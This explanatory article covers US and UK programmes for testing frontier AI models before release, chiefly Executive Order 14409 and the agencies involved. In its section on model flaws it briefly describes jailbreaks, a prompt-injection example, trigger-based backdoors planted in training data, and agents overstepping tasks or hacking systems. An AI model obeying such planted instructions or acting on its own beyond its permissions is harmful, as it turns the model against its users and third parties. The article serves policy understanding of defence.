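# Government programmes for finding vulnerabilities in AI models before release

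## What is a vulnerability in an AI model, and why look for it before release?

Since 2024, government bodies in the United States and Britain have tested advanced AI models before companies release them to the public. The testers look for ways to make a model misbehave and measure how much harm someone could do with it, especially by breaking into computers. They concentrate on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, such as writing, programming and analysing documents.

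The core of such a model is a very large set of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access (a *hosted* model), while others publish the weights for anyone to download (an *open-weight* model).

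Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they add *safeguards*: training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and controls on user accounts. Safeguards matter more when the model works as an *agent*, acting through tools, because it can then run programs, browse websites or send messages with little human supervision.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

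The terms *vulnerability* and *exploit* come from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, some of which cover only software errors. The broadest is "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect", which applies to an AI model as well as a web browser. An *exploit* is the input or program that takes advantage of the weakness. Finding a weakness and building an exploit for it are separate skills, as the research group Epoch AI points out, and an attacker needs both.

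A bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how the terms relate. Computers on the internet confirm to one another which pieces of data have arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature for confirming separate ranges of data, and the new code checked that the end of each range was plausible but not the start. This was usually harmless, but an attacker could send a start value roughly two billion away from the real one. The arithmetic then overflowed, and the machine treated a single number as both below one limit and above another. As a result, it deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

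The faulty code is the vulnerability and the malicious message is the exploit. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the bug was 27 years old when Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, found it. Until then it was a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's developers. OpenBSD has since issued a *patch*, an update that corrects the code. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it shows attackers where the bug was. Carlini and colleagues note that, for this reason, a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public and have a fix.

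### Three meanings of "finding vulnerabilities"

Public debate uses this one phrase for three different things, and each calls for a different response.

A *model flaw* is a weakness in an AI model, its safeguards or the system around it. The developer is responsible for fixing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of how people get round safeguards. A chatbot refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car, so a user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires need to touch. Each question looks innocent, and the chatbot answers both.

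*Cyber capability* is a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities or carry out other steps of an attack. Testers who measure it are measuring a strength of the model rather than looking for a flaw. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that make the model better at repairing code also make it better at attacking code. Since a capability can't be patched, the developer has to decide who may use the model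 and with what safeguards.

*Software vulnerabilities found with a model* are weaknesses in other people's ordinary programs, such as the OpenBSD bug. The people who maintain those programs have to fix the weaknesses, and they may have no connection with the AI company.

In practice, these problems make one another worse. A trick that defeats a model's safeguards is of little use to an attacker if the model is bad at hacking, but the same trick on a model like Mythos Preview could produce a working attack. This is a reason to study the problems together, and also why people confuse them. For example, a law firm's alert on Mondaq about Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the basis of the current US programme, has a summary about vulnerabilities "in" frontier AI models, while its opening sentence is about vulnerabilities that such models may identify. The order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial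 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models' cyber capabilities and software vulnerabilities, but has no provision on testing the models themselves for flaws.

### The main kinds of model flaw

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Early jailbreaks were as simple as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that is rarer in the training data, such as Swahili. Many leading models now resist most of the well-known tricks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. One public effort gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

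In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model act against its user while appearing to help. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might read a message containing an instruction to forward every password it can find. These attacks have become harder to carry out, but the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

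An attacker can also use the training data to plant *hidden behaviour* in a model. If they get the right text into the data a developer collects, the model may learn to respond to a trigger, for example by writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a tester who does not know the phrase may see nothing wrong. Developers filter their data, but filtering such large collections is expensive and error-prone.

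*Unwanted actions by agents* can happen without an attacker. An agent with a legitimate task may delete files it should have left alone, or use a password it came across. The damage can reach third parties. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that rogue agents had breached companies weeks before the White House completed its testing framework in August.

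Finally, there is *weak protection of the weights*, which is a fault in the developer's security more than in the model. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and warns that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

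### The case for testing before release, and against relying on it

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once the public has downloaded them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which will stop casual misusers, but private copies survive and people can pass them on. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Companies that have built products on it inherit its flaws, and the original developer cannot make them install a corrected version. A test after release can still warn people and perhaps improve the next model.

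The argument for looking before release is weaker for a hosted model, because the company can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. But some users may be hostile from the first day, and an attacker who obtains a working exploit then keeps it after the company fixes the vulnerability. Withdrawing a model after release is possible but disruptive. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was meeting Commerce Department officials in June 2026 over the suspension of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal.

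Developers also have a commercial reason to test early, because it leaves them more time to fix flaws before launch. A developer can adjust a filter fairly quickly, but a flaw in the weights may require another round of post-training and testing. Behaviour planted in the pre-training data could, at worst, force the developer to repeat a stage that takes weeks or months. If testers report such a flaw a few days before the planned launch, the developer must either delay or release a model it knows to be faulty.

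Developers also cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview to hack. According to Carlini and colleagues, its hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If nobody had tested for them, the company would have discovered them at the same time as its customers.

One objection to testing before release is that some flaws appear only in real use. Deployed agents encounter websites, tools and other agents that no tester thought to include. A small team with a few weeks cannot try everything that millions of users will try. The final product may also not exist yet during testing. Another company can later connect the model to its own customer records and filters, and the weakness may lie in that connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts much of this, and notes that some risks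 emerge only in new settings or through interactions beyond any developer's control.

Tests can also err in the other direction. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Similarly, a model that takes over an undefended practice network in a hacking test might fail on a real one where staff are watching for alarms.

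The objection is correct that a clean result before release does not certify a model as safe, and it would be a mistake for a government to treat it that way. But testers still have no reason to put off looking for the flaws they can find, especially in open-weight models. The limits of testing also support continued monitoring after release, and perhaps staged release, in which a developer gives the model to progressively larger groups so that real use begins while the developer can still withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic chose a version of staged release in April 2026.

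### How Claude Mythos Preview brought the matter to governments

The public first learned of the model on 26 March 2026, when a configuration error at Anthropic exposed thousands of unpublished files, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026). One was a draft blog post that called the new model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned of a coming wave of models that could outpace defenders.

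Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Instead, it offered the model to large companies and institutions, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

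*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried about the step from finding a flaw to using it. In one experiment, the company gave its models vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. These are a developer's figures about its own product, and a company gains some publicity from calling its model dangerous, but outside evidence is consistent with them. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development, and AISI reported that it was the first model to complete the 32-step attack.

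On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they understood the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Part of the concern was that an attack might stop banks from sending money at all. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's interest in AI partly to warnings about payment systems.

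The Federal Reserve warned banks about Anthropic's Mythos model but could not examine it. It went without access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions used the time to patch their software. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but the company decided which organisations joined its scheme.

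President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. The order does not name Mythos Preview, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* identifies that model as the main source of the concern behind the order. The article also says the order's plan for early access closely resembles Project Glasswing, with the government now among the first to see a model.

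## What does the US order of June 2026 provide for?

Executive Order 14409 is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so its deadlines apply to officials, and companies mostly take part voluntarily. Section 2 covers defending computers against AI-assisted attacks, and Section 3 covers early access to the models that are best at such attacks.

### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury's partners in government are the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity; the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic espionage and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

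The clearinghouse has to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that organisations don't scan the same programs. It also looks for vulnerabilities itself, checks whether they are real, decides which repairs matter most and helps to distribute the patches. The administration announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle.

All of this concerns ordinary software. In section 2, AI models are tools for the defenders. Under section 2(c), for example, CISA must help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its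 2027 budget.

### The classified benchmark

Section 3(a) gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which means scoring and comparing models on a standard set of tasks. The agencies also had to choose a threshold, and a model that passes it counts as a *covered frontier model*. The benchmarking process is classified, but agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

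The order leaves the final decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that a single official then sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

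There are reasons for some secrecy. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might reveal which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. But secrecy also means that a company has to ask whether its next model will be covered, because it cannot work this out for itself.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the order covers a model that can take over a company network even if its safeguards are excellent. It does not cover a model with less hacking ability, even if a one-line jailbreak gets that model to explain how to make a nerve agent.

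### The voluntary framework and its 30 days

Section 3(b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, also within 60 days. The framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help the government choose the *trusted partners* that will receive the model early. These partners are meant to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure.

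The government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period ends at that planned release rather than at the public release, a point news reports often get wrong. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's access would start on 1 September at the earliest and end on 1 October, two months before the public could use the model.

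The two dates can be far apart. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Under the order's wording, the window would have run before those organisations received the model. If the window ran before public release instead, it might never have started.

The Congressional Research Service and the Federation of American Scientists give the correct sequence, but three news reports do not. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes government testing up to 30 days before public release. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also describe access before public release.

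The difference affects how much time there is to find and fix problems. The stage with trusted partners comes on top of the 30 days, so the whole process could take considerably longer than a month. But the order sets no minimum length for that stage, and the 30 days are a maximum. A developer could give a model to the government for three days and to partners for another three, then publish it, without violating the order's text. The text also doesn't specify what happens when a developer has no partners and releases a model directly to the public.

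Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement in this order anyway, because he needed a new law or an existing statute granting the power, and the order invokes none. The clause limits only section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has since been voluntary "in name only".

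### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full.

The signed order is nearly identical to the draft, but it shortens the government's maximum time with a covered model from 90 days to 30. It also names the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft named only the NIST director. The other differences are minor wording changes. In both versions, the government's access comes before release to other trusted partners, and both contain the clause against licensing.

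Some reports made the difference between the draft and the signed order look larger than it was. The Next Web described the draft's 90 days as mandatory testing, although the draft called its framework voluntary. The Washington Times (2026) listed the expansion of a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists as new in the signed order, but the draft had the same provision. Confusion about the timing began in May, when Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, written from a summary of the draft, reported that companies would share models "at least 90 days before public release". The draft that leaked a few days later set a maximum of 90 days, counted back from an event other than public release.

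Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Gizmodo also relays two explanations from Politico. The first is that the heads of the largest AI companies could not attend and would have sent more junior executives. The second is that David Sacks, the administration's adviser on AI, had raised the industry's concerns with Trump the evening before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, however, had urged Trump to sign.

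According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. He approved the revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day.

These accounts are not fully consistent. If Sacks's main worry was that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, the revision didn't address it, since the draft already had the clause against licensing. The shorter window addresses the complaint about delay but leaves less time to fix flaws. Ninety days might be enough for testers to report a serious flaw, the developer to retrain the model and the testers to try again. Thirty days will often be too few, though neither version of the order provides for any of these steps.

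### What the text leaves out

None of these provisions directs anyone to search the models themselves for flaws. The words "jailbreak", "safeguard" and "red team" do not appear in the text.

The "software vulnerabilities" in section 2(d) can be read to include flaws in some of the code around an AI model, such as the server that runs it or the program that connects it to a user's e-mail. The term doesn't fit a jailbreak well, even though a model is also software. The order describes scanning for vulnerabilities, validating them and distributing patches, which suits a program with a faulty line of code. A model's tendency to answer a harmful question in Swahili has no faulty line, so its developer has to retrain the model or add a filter.

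The order does not forbid a search for model flaws. Once officials have access to a model, they could try to defeat its safeguards as well as measure its hacking ability, unless the conditions on "use" prevent them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the review may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and routes to abuse earlier. That is plausible, but it would depend on what officials chose to do and what each developer agreed to. Officials would not get access under section 3(b)(ii) to models below the hacking threshold.

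Other arrangements cover part of the gap. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 June Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. It also calls for AI systems adopted for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable, but these requirements apply to the government's own systems and not to models for the general public.

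The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows the order's text, describing a clearinghouse for "software vulnerabilities" and a benchmark for "cyber capabilities". Other accounts are less precise. NHPR mentions a clearinghouse for information on "vulnerabilities" without saying whose. Scientific American (2026) writes of a call to safeguard against "potential rogue AI actors", which could lead a reader to expect tests of whether models misbehave. Even the Congressional Research Service writes of "AI-related vulnerabilities", which could mean bugs found by an AI model or weaknesses inside one.

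Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, said that companies could still release powerful models under the order "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also complained that the order lacked clear guidance about the threats that reviewers identify.

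### What a provision on model flaws would need

If Congress or a future president added the missing provision, it would need at least seven elements to be workable. An instruction just to "test models for vulnerabilities" would leave officials and companies to argue about almost every practical step.

*Scope* means which models and which flaws the provision covers. Deciding which flaws to cover is difficult because determined attackers can find some jailbreak in almost any current model. A rule that treated every jailbreak as a reason for action would stop almost every release, so the provision would need a standard of severity. It could, for example, count only flaws that let an ordinary user get help with an attack on critical infrastructure or let an outsider take control of an agent.

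The provision would also have to name a tester and guarantee suitable access. Testers measuring a model's hacking ability may want a version that does not refuse, but to test its safeguards they need the version that customers will use, with its filters and account controls in place. The order's phrase "access to covered frontier models" could mean access to either version.

A *duty to report* would require testers to tell the developer what they found and would specify who else must be told. Without it, an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. The developer would then need *time to fix* the problem. The deadline should depend on the type of fix, because filters can be changed faster than weights.

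The testers should then *retest* the model, because a repair may stop only the exact attack they reported, or make the model refuse harmless requests. Finally, there has to be some *consequence* if the developer does not make an adequate repair, though it need not be a ban. The government could publish a warning or refuse to buy the model, or the developer could limit the release to approved users. A general power to block releases would probably require a law, for the reason Just Security gives.

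| Element | What a provision on model flaws would settle | What EO 14409 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, which flaws and how severe | Partly: models above a secret hacking threshold, but no flaws |
| Tester | Who searches for flaws | Partly: officials who measure hacking ability, but nobody to search for flaws |
| Access | Which version testers receive, with what tools and for how long | Partly: up to 30 days if the developer agrees, with no details of the version |
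| Duty to report | Who must tell whom, and how soon | No: agencies share assessments of hacking ability "as appropriate" |
| Time to fix | A deadline suited to the kind of flaw | No |
| Retest | A second test of the repaired model | No |
| Consequence | What follows if the developer does not fix the flaw | No: section 3(c) also rules out using section 3 for licensing |

Adding such a provision could delay fixes for models already in use. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, points out that a new model may fix a known flaw in the current one. A 30-day hold would then leave customers with the flaw for another month. This is a real drawback, and a longer process of testing, fixing and retesting would make it worse. It is less serious for hosted models, because the company can often add a filter to the old model in the meantime. A sensible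 provision could also let a developer release an urgent security fix without waiting.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the framework. Observers had expected to see it because the order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but has no such requirement for the framework. An official told Axios that documents may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

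The next day, officials met companies in Washington to go through the framework. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and that some were relying largely on memory to follow it.

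Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. It reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

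During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments. Only certain employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

If this account is right, the framework departs from the order in at least two ways. Its scope may be wider in one respect, because the order's threshold depends on hacking ability, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological or chemical weapons. It is narrower in another, because it leaves out open-weight models, which the order does not distinguish from hosted ones. The framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them.

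This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. One practical explanation is that many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Chinese companies have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. But American companies publish open models too, and a voluntary review could have included theirs.

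The preference for nearly finished models lets testers learn more about the product that people will use, and means developers don't have to hand over half-trained versions. But it leaves little time to repair any serious problem the testers find. The limits on employees could make this worse if they apply to the developer's own engineers, who would have to do the repairs.

According to Axios, the final version in August had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The omission drew attention because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

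Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Large companies that know the rules can plan around them, while smaller ones have to guess whether the rules will ever apply to them. There is a case for keeping test details from attackers, but hardly for withholding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for submitting one.

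The framework remained unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The September order and accord

On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an agreement with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. One instruction to federal agencies was to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

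The accord has more to do with flaws in models. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The Straits Times also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, an apparent response to the summer's hacking incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

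Of the seven elements, the accord supplies a kind of tester and a kind of report, which EO 14409 lacks for model flaws. But an auditor who checks a company's controls may never try to break the model. An audit could confirm, for example, that the company has a procedure for handling jailbreaks without establishing how many jailbreaks still work. The reports go to the company's own board. The reported terms include no repair deadline, retest or penalty, and they do not require an audit before each release. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

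The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing", while his colleague Shri Narayanan saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation.

Neither document led to publication of the August framework. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST at least publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. On 13 October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the framework was still not public, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

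## Which bodies run the tests?

Two US bodies have the main roles in testing models before release. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, decides under EO 14409 which models count as covered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of NIST in the Commerce Department, has tested unreleased models since 2024 under agreements with the companies that make them. Three other bodies help to design or coordinate the US programme. In Britain, AISI does the testing.

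| US body | Main work | Part in section 3 of EO 14409 | Say in which models count as covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Electronic espionage, protection of military networks | Develops the benchmark and framework jointly with CISA and the Treasury | Its director decides |
| CISA | Protection of civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Joint developer | The NSA must consult its director |
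| Treasury | Public finance and the financial system | Joint developer | None specified |
| National Cyber Director | Advice to the president on cybersecurity | Adviser | The NSA must consult him |
| NIST, which includes CAISI | Measurement and technical standards | Adviser, through the Commerce secretary | None specified |

The order's Federal Register text doesn't require the NSA director to consult anyone from NIST about the threshold. It also doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI was the only US body with a public record of testing frontier models before release.

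### The agencies in the order

The NSA specialises in breaking into computers and stopping others from doing so. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean using a model through the developer's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

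The NSA also uses these models. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency is experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's export controls on Anthropic.

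The NSA has little power over developers under the order. Its director can label a model as covered without the developer's agreement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the decision comes "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. But the label alone does not oblige the developer to do anything, and the developer can still decline to hand over the model.

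CISA can issue Binding Operational Directives, which are compulsory security instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it has no similar power over AI companies. In late April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Five weeks later, the order made CISA jointly responsible for a benchmark prompted largely by that model.

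The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the order lists it first among the developers of the classified benchmark. Its officials know banks and payment systems, which were among the administration's first worries about Mythos Preview, and this knowledge helps in deciding which repairs matter most. It is less clear what a finance ministry can contribute to designing a hacking test.

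The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates the agencies from the White House. His office also promotes American AI abroad, and the two jobs can conflict. At a security conference in August, he said the administration wanted US open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the White House told developers the same day that its testing programme would exclude open-weight models.

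It is uncertain whether these agencies have enough qualified people. The order's only provision on staff expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service found in July that the order did not make clear what resources the technical work would have or which organisations should do it. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, doubted that any agency had the expertise and staff to evaluate models fast enough to keep up with AI development (SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026)).

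In October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes no testing role for it. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the September accord, while Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. If the force changes who tests models, it will probably strengthen the intelligence agencies' role, since its chair oversees them.

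### CAISI, from safety institute to "super intelligence"

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* attributes them to CAISI, a name the institute did not yet have. Later in 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before release.

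Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) described the change as a reform that would make CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. The new name omits "safety", but the testing and the agreements with companies continued.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies that had signed to five. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

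In the same announcement, NIST confirms the widely reported figure that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gives no breakdown, but the number of models tested before release may be smaller, because the agreements also cover assessments after release and one model may have gone through several evaluations.

Under the agreements, developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so even before Trump signed EO 14409, a developer could have officials with security clearances test an unreleased model.

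The order came four weeks after this announcement. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) responded in *CAISI Letter* to reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. He asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

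CAISI still publishes some work. NIST's news list includes assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from after the order, as well as joint work with AISI. It also includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027. An instruction that covered only unreleased American models would be consistent with both the press reports and this list, but that is a guess.

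After Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence", the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the term "AI". A news item on the center's page about its assessment of GLM-5.2 still uses the name CAISI.

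NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, while the order assigns the classified benchmark to the NSA and its partners. CAISI's work is also broader in subject and includes biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. It also studies foreign models, which the voluntary framework is unlikely to cover.

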